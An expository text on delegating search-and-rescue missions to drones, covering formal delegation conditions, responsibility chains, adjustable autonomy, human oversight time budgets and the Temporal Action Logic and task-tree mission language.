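6. MutualBel(A, B, all of the above and SociallyCommitted(B, A, τ)). Both believe that all these conditions hold and that the contractor owes the task to the delegator.

The second and sixth conditions describe different commitments. A drone could be committed to a task, keeping it on its list and working towards it, without owing it to anyone. A social commitment is a contract, so the delegator has a claim on the contractor. Mutual belief requires that both parties believe the same thing, that each believes the other believes it, and so on without end.

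The drone, as contractor, takes on nearly all the duties. The operator, as delegator, has to want the result, intend that the drone produce it and share the mutual belief, but doesn't have to stay reachable, watch the video or answer a question within a minute. Those operator duties matter as much for human oversight as the drone's, and a service would have to add them.

### From a written mission to an accepted one

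Doherty and colleagues turn the speech act into a procedure. The operator describes the mission, for example through a graphical interface, and the ground station's software converts it into a tree of subtasks. In the mountain search, the top of the tree might be "search the valley before 21:30", with "search the gully" and "search the east slope" below it.

The ground station then broadcasts a query for agents with the fixed abilities that the top task needs. Those that qualify send bids, which might reflect how long each would need to finish its existing work plus this task. A bid is only a rough estimate, used to decide which agent to try first. The ground station sends the best bidder a call for proposals, and the drone must now check properly whether it can do the task. It can still refuse because its situation has changed or its estimate was wrong.

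If the task is just a goal, the drone has to produce a plan before it can accept, because it generally can't tell from the goal alone whether the goal is achievable for it. It then repeats the same procedure for each subtask, querying other agents, collecting bids and calling for proposals. It may keep some of the subtasks, but it isn't allowed to pass on the whole top task, because that would make it an unnecessary middleman.

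Each agent provisionally reserves the time and equipment it will need. Otherwise, a drone could offer to search the east slope and then take another job before anyone confirmed the offer. Sometimes an early choice makes a later one impossible, for example when a slow drone gets the longest leg and the mission can no longer meet its deadline. The procedure then goes back to get a different proposal.

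Once every subtask has a contractor, the ground station presents the whole arrangement to the operator, who can accept it, reject it or ask for an alternative. Accepting it sends a message down the tree that turns the reservations into commitments. Rejecting it releases the drones. Asking for an alternative resumes the search where it left off. If no arrangement works, the operator learns that the delegation has failed and can change the mission.

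During the flight, a drone may change details such as its speed, provided it stays within the agreed constraints. It needs its delegator's confirmation before making any change that would break them.

The overall task always goes to one agent rather than a group. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, show why group requests are awkward by comparing "All of you stand up!", which everyone has to act on, with "Someone shut the door!", which needs only one person. An operator who told two drones "one of you search the gully" would need another rule to stop each from leaving it to the other. With a single agent, the operator always knows which drone has the job.

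### What the operator's approval checks

Doherty and colleagues say that the operator's approval "serves as a verification" that the mission specification was correct and complete. By the definitions used so far, it is closer to validation. The software has already checked that, as far as the drones know, they can satisfy all the constraints together, but it can't check whether the operator set the right ones.

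It also can't check the goal. The procedure assumes the first precondition, on the grounds that no agent should request a task it doesn't want executed. This is reasonable for a drone that passes on part of its own job. It is much less safe for a person using a menu, since the φ in the software may differ from what the person had in mind, and approval is the only step at which anyone compares the two.

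How well delegation works depends on what the operator sees. Doherty and colleagues allow the ground station to show a tree, a formal specification or a picture suited to the kind of mission. A rescue crew would probably read only the picture. But if the map only colours the gully green, it looks the same whether or not the search includes the overhangs. A useful display would also have to show the ground the drones will not search.

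### Who is responsible for a delegated task

Norman and Reed draw on the legal principle *qui facit per alium facit per se*, which means that whoever acts through another acts in person. In their logic, if the operator is responsible for the drone being responsible for an outcome, then both are responsible for it, so the operator remains responsible after delegating to the drone.

A drone can't pay damages or lose its licence, so a person or organisation must answer for what it does. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for identifying software agents, distinguishes ownership from delegation. Ownership binds an agent to the human who answers for it, while delegation gives the agent a temporary right to act. In the paper's example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The right to trade then expires, but Alice still owns the agent. An organisation that operates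 rescue drones is in roughly Alice's position.

**The drone is wrong about what it can do.** Suppose the drone's software predicts 24 minutes of flight, but the cold cuts this to 17. The drone accepts the gully task and has to turn back before the top. All four preconditions held, because they only required beliefs. But the fourth postcondition requires that the drone can do the task, and it couldn't. On a strict reading, the delegation never succeeded, even though every message arrived and the operator's screen showed an accepted task.

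Doherty and colleagues partly recognise the problem, since they accept that a drone can only believe it will manage a task. In their software, "can" in effect means that the constraints have a solution, given what the drone knows. On that reading, the postcondition was true and anyone could have checked it, but it was a much weaker claim. This reading is better for verification, as long as nobody presents the result to the operator as a guarantee.

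In the procedure, the operator believes that the drone can do the task because the drone has said so and the operator trusts it. If the drone is wrong about this, the operator will be wrong too, so the operator's belief is not an independent check.

Responsibility depends on where the 24-minute figure came from. If the manufacturer's battery model ignored temperature, the fault is mostly the manufacturer's. If the manual warned about cold and the crew flew an old battery anyway, the fault lies with the operating organisation. An operator who accepted a plausible estimate has done little wrong, but still has to tell the commander which part of the gully remains unsearched.

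**The operator approves without understanding.** Suppose the goal in the software is to photograph all ground visible from above, but the operator thinks this includes the overhangs and presses "accept". If A, the delegating agent, is the operator, the first precondition was false and there was no proper delegation. In the procedure, however, A is normally the ground station, which asks the operator for approval at the end. Every formal condition can then be true, and a check of S-Delegate would not find the misunderstanding because it is between the operator and the ground station.

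Responsibility for a decision should depend on how much control the operator had, not only on who pressed the button. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which a human has no meaningful control and is there mainly to absorb the liability. The paper is about AI agents in general, but the warning also applies to search and rescue drones. The operating organisation should bear most of the responsibility if it gives a tired operator ten seconds and an unreadable display, but the operator should bear most of it if the display clearly marked the overhangs as excluded and there was time to look.

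Tomašev and colleagues recommend adding some friction to important approvals, such as requiring a justification, but they also point out that people who receive too many requests start approving them by habit. For a search, the operator could mark on the map one place that the drone will not cover, and the software could compare this with the plan. This check would take a few seconds and might well have caught the overhangs. If it were required before every flight, operators would probably start doing it without thinking.

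**A drone delegates a decision to an overloaded operator.** The drone in the gully detects a warm shape on the next slope, outside its permitted area, and asks the operator to decide whether it should go and look. The drone is now the delegator and the operator is the contractor, who has to believe that they can make the decision. But the operator is on the radio to the helicopter crew and doesn't see the request.

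If the operator doesn't accept, no delegation has taken place. The drone keeps its original task and limits, and the operator hasn't taken on the decision. This is a strength of the definition because many systems would log "operator notified, 21:04", which an investigator might later read as if the operator had taken charge.

The weak point in the agreement is the drone's assumption that the operator can decide, because the drone has very little information about how busy the operator is. The ground station could help estimate this by counting unanswered requests and timing recent replies. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. The same limit applies to an operator with several drones.

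In this search, the drone should have asked the observer, who is already watching the thermal images. It also needs an instruction for when nobody replies, such as to record the position, keep searching the gully and ask again in a minute. If that instruction is missing or bad, whoever configured the drone and the organisation that approved it are responsible. An operator who accepts the question and then forgets it is responsible for the lapse, though the organisation may have made it likely by giving one person too much to do.

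**A subtask passes through three agents and fails.** The police lend the search a third drone. The operator delegates the valley to the first drone, which delegates the gully to the second. The second drone assigns the police drone to relay its video, but the police drone leaves its position two minutes early. Some of the video never arrives, nobody notices, and the commander hears that the gully is empty.

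Tomašev and colleagues hold each agent in such a chain responsible for everything it accepted, even when a subcontractor is at fault. The operator holds the first drone to its agreement, the first drone holds the second to theirs, and so on down the chain. Each agent checks its own subcontractor's work and passes a signed statement back up. This makes sense between companies that can sue each other. When one fire service owns all the drones, every claim ends up with that service, and the record is mainly useful for finding the fault. For the borrowed drone, however, the police and the rescue team need to have agreed beforehand who is responsible for it.

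The operator's responsibility for missing pictures depends on how responsibility passes through delegation. Norman and Reed discuss a consultant who releases a psychiatric patient, who then goes home and kills his family. Under a weaker rule, the consultant is responsible for making the killing possible, which may be negligence. Under a stronger rule, the consultant could be directly responsible for the killing. They argue that legal systems do not generally accept the stronger rule, and it would also be harsh on the operator. The operator approved an arrangement in which pictures could go missing. Whether that was negligent depends on whether the operator could have foreseen the loss. Foreseeing it gets harder with each link in the chain of delegation.

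The operator can limit how far a task is delegated. In the Linköping scheme, a delegator may forbid the contractor to delegate further. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which deals with permissions for AI agents, allows finer control by capping the number of times a task may pass down the chain. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. A drone has no money to cover liability, so only the second option is useful. Each of these limits will make some missions impossible to arrange. A rescue team might accept that for video relays, but not for a search with lives at stake and few drones.

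Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that a delegator also has to decide who checks the result, which can be the contractor, a third agent, the delegator or nobody. S-Delegate doesn't specify who. In the gully, each drone reported on its own part of the work, and even a perfect record of who had agreed to do what for whom would not have revealed the missing pictures in time. A search needs a separate check that compares the pictures received with the ground the drone was supposed to cover. The observer or software at the ground station could do this.

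### Whether a human and a drone can have a mutual belief

The sixth postcondition is difficult to meet even between two machines. Suppose the operator accepts the proposal, but the message to the drone is lost behind a ridge. The ground station's records show the drone as committed, while the drone has only a provisional reservation. The drone could send receipts for the messages it gets, but a receipt can be lost too, and so can the receipt for the receipt. No number of messages over an unreliable link can make both ends certain in this way, which is a standard result in computer science. Belief is easier to achieve than certainty because both ends can assume that the link worked, although they will sometimes be wrong.

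The drone has even less information when the other party is human. It receives only a button press, which is the same whether the operator has studied the plan or just wants to close the window. The operator may know nothing about what the drone's software contains. The delegation procedure does not provide the shared sense of purpose that human colleagues rely on.

Longin and Nguyen describe a long-running argument for defining delegation agreements by what outsiders can observe, such as commitments and permissions, instead of by what the parties think. They defend starting from mental states because they hold that the observable facts only express them. They may be right about what delegation is, but the observable definition is more useful for verifying that a human controls a drone, because an investigator can examine messages but not beliefs.

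A rescue service could therefore replace mutual belief with a weaker requirement, a recorded exchange of three messages. The drone repeats back the goal, the limits and the area it will not search, the operator accepts that exact statement, and the drone confirms that it received the acceptance before it starts. An investigator could then use the record to establish what each side had agreed to. The record would not show whether operators understood the statements they accepted, so the service would have to test that with its own crews.

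## How much the drone may decide and who may step in

Once a drone accepts a task, the operator still needs to know how much it may decide and who can change that in flight. Adjustable autonomy is the ability to vary how much a drone decides for itself, within limits the delegator sets. In mixed-initiative interaction, either the human or the machine may make a request or start a negotiation.

The two work together when a drone can't complete its task within its limits. Suppose a headwind slows the drone in the gully so that it can't finish by 21:30 at its permitted height. Flying higher would let it finish on time, because each pass would cover a wider strip, but only the operator can relax the height limit, so the drone has to open a negotiation. The operator then chooses between a coarser search, a later finish and a partial search. The operator can also open a negotiation, for instance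 when the helicopter is due early.

Mixed initiative doesn't require a very capable machine. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers 36 papers on software that helps people explore data, and in 20 of them the software only offers the user a few options. Likewise, a drone that can do little more than hover can still prompt its operator for the next destination.

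### A level on a scale or a set of limits

Engineers often describe autonomy with a numbered scale. In *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), software at level 1 keeps operators on the ground informed and can do little or nothing on its own. At level 2 it also forecasts risks and works out responses, but people have to start them. At level 3 it handles faults without approval but still submits its mission plans to people. At level 4 it carries out those plans and reports afterwards.

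A numbered level is quick to say over a radio and easy to teach, but it has to cover many different decisions. Even level 3 of the spacecraft scale lets the software handle faults freely while giving it very little freedom with the mission. The best-known scale, by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, has ten levels. At level 5 the machine acts only if a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) groups both levels as shared control, but if the operator is too busy on the radio to respond, the machine waits at level 5 and acts at level 6.

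For Doherty and colleagues, by contrast, autonomy is simply the freedom that the task and its constraints leave. One way to write this down is to let P be all the plans that would achieve the goal and C the set of constraints. The drone's freedom is then

F(C) = {p in P : p satisfies every constraint in C}.

Adding a constraint can remove plans from F(C) but never add one. Suppose the drone can search the gully at four heights (30, 40, 50 or 60 metres) and three speeds, starting with the middle or the walls, and then land at any of four sites. That gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 96 plans.

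| Constraint added | Plans left |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Stay between 30 and 50 metres | 72 |
| Finish by 21:30, which rules out the slowest speed | 48 |
| Land at one of the two sites away from the helicopter | 24 |
| Start with the middle | 12 |
| Fly at 40 metres and medium speed, and land at site A | 1 |

The top row shows open delegation and the bottom row shows closed delegation. If the wind then makes medium speed impossible, the drone has no plan left and must refuse the task or ask the operator to relax a constraint.

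The number of plans a drone may choose from is only a rough guide to how important its discretion is. A drone with a single route that may choose whether to drop a radio on someone has more important discretion than one with 96 ways to take photographs. Often two drones can't be ranked by autonomy, though a numbered scale has to rank them. For example, if one may choose its height but not its landing site, and the other the reverse, neither set of plans contains the other.

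Levels are still useful as names for sets of constraints that a service has prepared in advance. They can also describe what a person takes control of. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a design for teams of different robots, the operator can change the mission's priorities for the whole team, alter one robot's current task, or drive a robot directly, which gives the most control but needs continuous input.

### The flotation device and the rescue boat

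DroneResponse is a system for emergency missions with several drones. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame developed it with firefighters from South Bend, Indiana. In a river rescue, its drones use image recognition to look for a person in the water. When one finds somebody, it sends the position to the rescue boat, and another drone can bring a flotation device.

A device that lands in the water just as the boat arrives could hinder the rescuers. Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, use this case to tell three arrangements apart:

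- With a human in the loop, the drone waits for a person to dispatch it and asks for input on specific tasks.
- With a human on the loop, the drone may start the delivery by itself, and a person may cancel it.
- In human-machine teaming, the person and the drone pool what they know and decide together.

It makes sense for the drone and the people on the mission to pool information because each has some that the other lacks. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a drone that compares the rescue boat's expected arrival with the time a delivery would take. The boat crew can correct the arrival time. The incident commander can see from the video whether the person is conscious or already sitting safely on a rock, and whether branches are in the way.

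Agrawal and colleagues classified this exchange as "human on the loop" in 2020, but two years later much the same exchange was the model example of teaming. The labels therefore work better for single decisions than for whole systems. "Deciding together" is also an incomplete instruction, because it doesn't specify what the drone should do if the commander disagrees or doesn't answer.

The drone can fly to the victim without approval, since it can always turn back, and then hover out of the boat's way. It can't take back a device it has dropped, so a person should probably have to approve the drop when the boat is only a minute away. If the boat is ten minutes away, the victim is struggling and nobody replies to the drone's request, the victim could die while the drone waits, and a service might reasonably let it drop the device without approval. The service has to agree with its boat crews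 beforehand on the cut-off between these cases. It also has to decide how old an arrival estimate can be before the drone stops relying on it.

### Finding the decisions that need a human

A rescue service has to find all such decisions before a mission, and most are less obvious than this one. Agrawal and colleagues start from four types of interaction: people and drones share information, people give feedback or commands, people raise or lower a drone's autonomy, and drones explain what they have done.

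They then supply a vocabulary, called a meta-model, for describing each case. A *role* is a complex behaviour such as searching, tracking or delivering. Each role involves *autonomous decisions*, such as whether to release the device. To make a decision, the software reads a *knowledge base*, which might hold the boat's expected arrival time, and checks whether it has *permission*. It then records the decision and the reason for it. A person can affect the outcome by adding information ("the boat is one minute away"), changing a permission ("don't release without asking") or issuing a command ("release now").

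Adding information interferes the least of these. In a modelled building fire, firefighters notice smoke at one end while the drones are mapping the building. They report the smoke without giving an order, the drones revise their plan, and one starts looking through the windows with its thermal camera. This keeps the firefighters' workload low, but they have to trust the software to draw the right conclusion.

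The service fills in the model by answering 17 probing questions. Two are about what people and drones need to know and how they will find out. Four are about feedback and commands, including what triggers them and whether the drone must obey regardless of what it knows. Four are about when a drone should explain itself and whether its explanation might lead a person to overrule it. The other seven are about autonomy: what the drone normally decides, the limits imposed by safety, law or trust, how someone would tighten or loosen those limits, and what extra help the crew would then need.

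Answering the questions shows that a drone tracking a victim will fly home by default when its battery runs low, but will first look for a replacement, which the other drones choose among themselves. It also shows that the crew wants to be able to overrule that choice. The specification therefore includes a command that gives the tracking role to a particular drone and stops the automatic selection, because otherwise two drones might turn up.

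A default that is safe for the drone, such as returning home, can be wrong for the victim. In discussions about sailors who fall overboard, the US Navy raised the case of a floating drone that finds someone with no other help nearby. Its return-to-home function would switch off, so that the drone would come down on the water when its battery ran out and serve as a beacon. A person could switch the function back on.

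The evidence for the method is thin. Agrawal and colleagues built it mostly from their own group's projects, answered the questions for the fire from notes of earlier meetings, and had not yet put the resulting models into working drones. The meta-model also leaves out the people involved. It can show that someone may withdraw a permission, but not whether that is the drone operator, the incident commander or the boat crew. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on the ethics of drone swarms in crises, raises some of the missing questions, such as who sets the thresholds at which autonomy shifts and whether operators can always see, contest or stop a shift.

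### A control loop with a person in it

Many self-adapting machines run on a loop known as MAPE-K, in which they monitor their surroundings, analyse the data, plan a change and execute it, drawing on shared knowledge. A drone might measure the wind, work out that it will run short of battery, plan a shorter route and fly it. The standard loop has no role for a person, but the 2022 paper by Cleland-Huang and colleagues adds one at each step.

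During monitoring, the system also collects information about what people want, how busy they are and how fast they respond. During analysis, it gives them a live view, because a still picture can be out of date within seconds. During planning, people can change the goals or take over a task, and the system can change how often it sends alerts if replies are getting slower. During execution, people and drones sometimes work closely together and sometimes separately. The design aims for eight qualities from earlier research on teamwork, such as people being able to see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it.

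The screen disables buttons for actions that are currently impossible, such as asking for video from a drone that has switched its camera off to save power. Alerts have priorities, so the screen always shows essential ones and leaves out minor ones when there are too many.

The rule for unanswered requests is more questionable. When a drone sees what might be a person but its software rates the detection as unreliable, it asks a human to confirm or reject it. If nobody answers within a waiting period, the system logs a "human failure to respond" and returns the decision to the drone. That is fine for deciding whether to keep watching an object in the water, since a mistake wastes only a few minutes, but it would be a bad rule for dropping the flotation device next to a boat. The log entry also attributes the failure to the human, who may never have had a realistic chance to reply.

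People and software can also work against each other. Cleland-Huang and colleagues call this a tug-of-war and cite the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which automatic software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. In their drone example, sunlight glinting off a river confuses the sensors and triggers an automatic landing. The operator orders the drone to climb, but the sensors fail again and it starts to land again. Their simple solution is to detect the cycle and reduce the drone's autonomy until a person restores it. This works if the person is right and the communication link holds, but it would keep the drone in the air even if a real fault had triggered the landing.

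### Cognitive guardrails for a swarm

The 2020 and 2022 designs assume that engineers can list the drone's decisions in advance. That is difficult when drones are looking for clues, because a clue could be almost anything. Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, use a large language model to judge what an object means for the search. In one of their examples, a drone searching for a missing cyclist with a red bike found a blue one. The model was asked twice whether the blue bike was relevant, and it answered yes once and no once. The researchers therefore set limits, or guardrails, on the model's conclusions.

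Their system, CAIRN, keeps a probability for each of five search strategies: searching the region around the last known position, trails, waterways, shelters or contours. If a clue supports strategy s with strength γ, the new probability is

P_new(s) = (1 + γ) P_old(s) / (1 + γ P_old(s)),

and the system divides the other probabilities by the same denominator so that the total remains 1. Suppose the region search stands at 65% and waterways at 12%, and a drone finds the missing child's red hat in a lake, a clue with strength 0.8. Waterways rises to about 20% and the region search falls to about 59%.

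When one strategy dominates, as it still does here, a drone may act within that strategy or switch to it, but needs a person's approval to switch to another. When the probabilities are nearly equal, it may switch between the leading strategies and only has to notify the operator. Other guardrails apply in both cases. The drone may make a minor detour, such as two minutes to inspect a red object in a tree, but must queue major ones for people or the swarm's planner to consider. Separate language-model agents check each plan for safety, ethical and legal problems and pass it to the operator if they can't agree. A safety envelope sets hard limits, such as on height, distance and battery reserve, that no reasoning can override.

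Oddly, the approval rule gives the drones the most freedom to change strategy when their software's confidence is lowest. There is a case for this, because if four strategies look equally good, choosing the wrong one probably does little harm. But the operator then has to follow the most changes just when the search is most confusing. Researchers cited by Agrawal and colleagues found that frequent changes in autonomy levels left operators less aware of the situation. A rule based on what the drone might damage, as in the flotation case, would be easier to defend than one based on its software's confidence. The language-model checkers may also make the same mistakes as the planner, and only the safety envelope works independently of the reasoning.

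The team tested CAIRN in simulation, with seven kinds of lost person, 20 clues and three locations. In one search for a lost girl, seven drones found her doll near the starting point and correctly ignored a pair of spectacles. When they found her hat by the lake, the system asked the operator to confirm a change of strategy, and a drone then found her on the shore. These runs show the rules can work as intended. The paper doesn't report how often the system succeeded or compare it with a plain grid search. The simulation left out collision avoidance, and the researchers chose the clues and set many of the probabilities themselves. They planned to put the system on real drones by autumn 2025.

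Each stage that used the language model, GPT-4o, took 30 to 45 seconds, so five reasoning stages in a row would take two and a half to nearly four minutes, though newer models may well be faster. This delay is acceptable for deciding where to search next, but much too long for deciding whether to release something over a moving boat.

### What written requirements leave out

By 2026, researchers had proposed many requirements for dividing decisions between people and robots, but these were scattered across standards and papers. Mavridou and colleagues, at NASA Ames Research Center and the University of Manchester, sorted 361 of them into six categories and 21 subcategories. When they tried the scheme on another 448 requirements from six fields, 412 fitted an existing subcategory. A rescue service could use the list to find gaps in its own specification.

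The taxonomy also distinguishes who is directing the drone at the moment, which may change during a flight, from the authority that people always keep, whoever is directing it. Saying that "the human is in control" conflates the two. When something fails, for example, the robot usually detects the fault and makes itself safe, a human usually chooses what to do next, and both may carry it out.

Only four of the 448 requirements concerned overriding or shutting down the robot, and none of these were among the 61 from emergency response. Just one of the 448 dealt with recovering from a failure. None of the emergency requirements called for the system to monitor how the human was coping. The emergency requirements came from only four sources, so they don't show that rescue drones lack stop buttons, but they do suggest that researchers in this field spend much more effort describing what robots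 can do than how people can stop them.

### When stepping in can make a difference

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four things an overseer needs: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. A stop button that doesn't work gives only the appearance of power. An operator who has watched a quiet screen for four hours may have too little attention left to use even a working button.

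Knowledge is the hardest of the four to provide on a search. An operator may see that the drone has left the gully without knowing whether it is avoiding a cable or following a false clue. If it is avoiding a cable, an operator who orders it back to prevent an accident could cause one. *HECTOR* (2026), on supervising fleets of robots, notes that many systems give people only static displays or plans to review afterwards, so operators may have to resort to controlling the robots by hand.

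The overseer also needs more than one option, because approving the only plan on offer is a weak form of control, even if the plan is good. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. Those whom the software allowed only one action felt less responsible for a crash than those who had at least two.

Then there is time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. A drone adds its own delays before and after the human's part, and all of them have to fit into the time available:

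detection + alert + understanding + decision + command + effect < time to harm.

The time available to step in runs from when the problem arises until it is too late to prevent the harm. Suppose a drone is 60 seconds from dropping the flotation device when the boat speeds up, making the drop dangerous. The figures below are illustrative.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Detection: software notices that the boat will arrive first | 5 |
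| Alert: the warning reaches the commander | 2 |
| Understanding: the commander checks the map and video | 20 |
| Decision: the commander chooses to cancel | 5 |
| Command: the commander presses the button and the link carries the order | 4 |
| Effect: the drone stops the release | 2 |
| Total | 38 |

The commander has 22 seconds to spare. If the warning arrives at the start of a 30-second radio call, the total is 68 seconds and the device is already in the water. The same thing happens if the commander must first spend 30 seconds on another drone's alert. A service should therefore test the budget with a busy operator, because the average response time does not show these delays.

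Experiments can make it seem that people have more time to respond than they do. In the study by Faas and colleagues, the video paused while participants waited ten seconds after the alarm for their options to appear and then took up to seven more to choose. A real drone flying at ten metres per second would cover 170 metres in those 17 seconds.

For a human's right to intervene to count as a safeguard, a service should be able to show that:

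1. a particular person has the authority to step in and is free to pay attention;
2. that person can see what the drone is doing, what it will do next and why;
3. at least one available action would prevent the harm, and it works in the drone's current state;
4. the whole sequence fits the time budget, even when the operator is busy;
5. the drone has a safe instruction for when nobody answers or the link fails.

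The fourth condition matters most when an act can't be undone, because the person has to step in before the act happens. A service that can't meet this condition can make the drone ask first or wait somewhere harmless, as with the hover beside the river. Sometimes neither is possible. A helicopter flying at 50 metres per second covers 1.9 kilometres in 38 seconds, which is one more reason to settle before take-off how the drones make way for it.

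## Writing a mission so that a machine can check it

A rescue service has to give the drone its pre-flight decisions in writing, usually as a list of waypoints with camera instructions for each one. Doherty and colleagues object that such lists are slow to write, prone to mistakes and impossible for software to check for correctness. The lists also omit the reasons for choosing each waypoint, so if the wind picks up, the drone can't determine which ones matter and which were only convenient.

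They want a mission language that operators can read, even under time pressure. Every expression should have exactly one meaning, so that the operator, the programmer and a later investigator all read it the same way. The language should also be close to what the drone executes, and it should let the operator leave choices open, such as which of two bases the drone lands at. If the language forces a choice, an operator with no preference will pick a base at random, and the drone will have to treat that as an order.

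These aims conflict. Ordinary English is readable and leaves many details open, but one sentence can mean several things. Program code is unambiguous, but few operators can read it. The Linköping group therefore uses a logic to define what a mission means, a tree of tasks that the drones share and execute, and a translation between the two.

### An exact description of flying somewhere

The logic is Temporal Action Logic (TAL). Like other temporal logics, it is a formal language for stating what is true at which times. It describes the world through features whose values can change, such as a drone's position, its fuel and whether it is hovering. An action has preconditions, effects and constraints that apply while it is running.

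In the 2013 paper, the action fly-to(drone, x′, y′), lasting from time t to time t′, has roughly this definition:

- At t, the drone must have at least as much fuel as the trip will use.
- If it does, it stops hovering at the next moment.
- By t′ it has reached (x′, y′), and its fuel has dropped by the amount the trip uses.
- The duration t′ − t lies between a minimum and a maximum flight time for that trip.

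The last line leaves the duration partly open, because nobody knows it exactly in advance.

Flying to the gully doesn't change how many radios the drone is carrying, but nothing in the four lines of the definition rules out such a change. TAL therefore includes a rule that a feature keeps its value unless an action or a known side effect changes it.

If the drone sets off with too little fuel, this rule's precondition fails, so none of the effects follow and in the logic the drone stays where it was. A real drone would come down somewhere along the way. The definition describes successful flights exactly but doesn't cover failed ones, so the software has to check the fuel before take-off. The definition also leaves out height and wind, which a mountain rescue service would have to add.

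This logic gives the mission a fixed meaning, which engineers can use to judge the faster checks that run on board. The drones rely on those checks during a mission and don't prove theorems in the logic itself.

### Combining actions into a mission

Larger tasks all have the form "with variables do task where constraints". The variables are the values that someone still has to choose, and the constraints limit the choice. A simplified version for the gully might be:

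with drone, t1, t2, t3, t4 do ([t1, t2] fly-to(drone, gully); [t3, t4] film(drone, gully)) where has-thermal-camera(drone) and t4 ≤ 21:30

The semicolon puts the two actions in order. The whole expression means that, for some drone and some times, both actions happen and both constraints hold. Any drone with a thermal camera will do. An operator who wants a particular one adds "drone = drone 1" to the constraints.

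The task can be a single action, a sequence, several tasks at once, a choice between two tasks, a loop, or the same task for every drone that meets some condition. Each part can have its own variables and constraints, so a drone that takes over part of a mission also gets the constraints on that part.

Familiar words have exact meanings here that aren't always the expected ones. The steps in a sequence must happen in order without overlapping, but there can be gaps between them. The drone could fly to the gully, hover for ten minutes and then start filming. Adding the constraint t2 = t3 would rule out the delay. Doherty, Landén and Heintz point out in *A Distributed Task Specification Language for Mixed-Initiative Delegation* that "concurrent" tasks must fall within the same period but don't have to overlap. A commander who needs to see both ends of the gully at the same moment has to add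 that as a constraint.

Even the meaning of "before" can vary between systems. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), a later task may begin once the earlier one has begun, whereas in a Linköping sequence the earlier task must have ended. Two services that lent each other drones could therefore agree on the order of every task but disagree about when a drone may leave.

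### The Fukushima mission

Doherty and colleagues demonstrate the language with a hypothetical mission at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which a tsunami wrecked in 2011. In it, four drones monitor a reactor while others look for injured people.

The mission is built from small parts. In the smallest, one drone hovers at a fixed point, measures radiation and films the reactor, starting and ending all three activities together. The drone must be hardened against radiation and equipped for surveillance. The next part sends four drones to points on four sides of the reactor, all at the same distance from it. They can arrive at different times, but they must then monitor the reactor over the same interval, for at least a minimum duration.

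Every drone that can scan for people searches its own grid squares until none are left. The complete mission then fits on one line: scan with all available drones between time 0 and time 1,000 and, in parallel, monitor grid square (20, 25) from three squares away, finishing by time 300.

The operator doesn't have to name any drones. Whoever writes that last line doesn't have to remember the radiation hardening either, because that requirement is attached to the smallest part and applies wherever a larger part uses it.

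However, the mission depends on someone having already divided the grid among the drones. If a square belongs to no drone, no loop reaches it. Every loop still ends normally, and the drones complete the mission as written without searching that square. Software that compared the flights with the mission would find no error. A constraint that every square must belong to some drone would solve this, but someone has to think of adding it.

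Few firefighters would want to type formulas like these, and Doherty and colleagues expect operators to rely instead on libraries of ready-made actions and on interfaces designed for particular kinds of mission. The people who build those tools, or who inspect a mission before a flight, still need to be able to read the formulas.

### Task specification trees

The drones themselves work with a task specification tree. Each node in the tree is a task. Some nodes are actions, such as scanning an area, and others control the order of the nodes below them. A goal node contains only a desired result, and a drone still has to plan the actions to achieve it.

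Every node has parameters for the start time, the end time and the agent that will do the task. It may also have other parameters, such as a speed or an area, and constraints on all its parameters. The operator or a drone can fill in a missing value.

The tree describes the tasks, and a separate program on each aircraft, called an executor, carries them out. A large helicopter and a small quadrotor can therefore fly the same "scan area" node differently.

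Different drones can store nodes of the same tree. A drone that delegates a task sends only the node's identifier, and the recipient requests the details and can make its own copy. A team working behind ridges would want every drone to make that copy before take-off, because a drone might not be able to request the details later.

Software can translate a mission from TAL into a tree and, once the drones have planned any goals, back again. Most of the work is in spelling out what the ordering words imply. For a sequence of two tasks, the tree needs the explicit constraint

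start of sequence ≤ start of task 1 ≤ end of task 1 ≤ start of task 2 ≤ end of task 2 ≤ end of sequence.

Because the two notations correspond, anything an engineer proves about the mission in the logic also holds for the tree. It holds for the flight only if the executors do what their nodes require, which the translation can't establish.

After the flight, the tree contains the values the drones used, the errors that occurred and the repairs they made. An investigator could compare these with the original instructions.

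### Two areas and a deadline

The Linköping papers repeatedly use a small tree in which two drones scan areas A and B at the same time, and then the first drone flies to another place. The distances and speeds below are illustrative.

Drone 1 has to fly 6,000 metres of parallel tracks over area A and can scan at up to 10 metres per second. Drone 2 has to fly 9,000 metres over area B and can scan at up to 12 metres per second. Drone 1's last leg is 2,000 metres at 10 metres per second. The operator wants everything finished within 900 seconds.

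If S and E are the start and end times of each task and the mission starts at 0, the constraints are:

- E_A = S_A + 6,000 / v1, where v1 ≤ 10
- E_B = S_B + 9,000 / v2, where v2 ≤ 12
- E_last = S_last + 2,000 / 10
- S_last ≥ E_A and S_last ≥ E_B
- E_last ≤ 900

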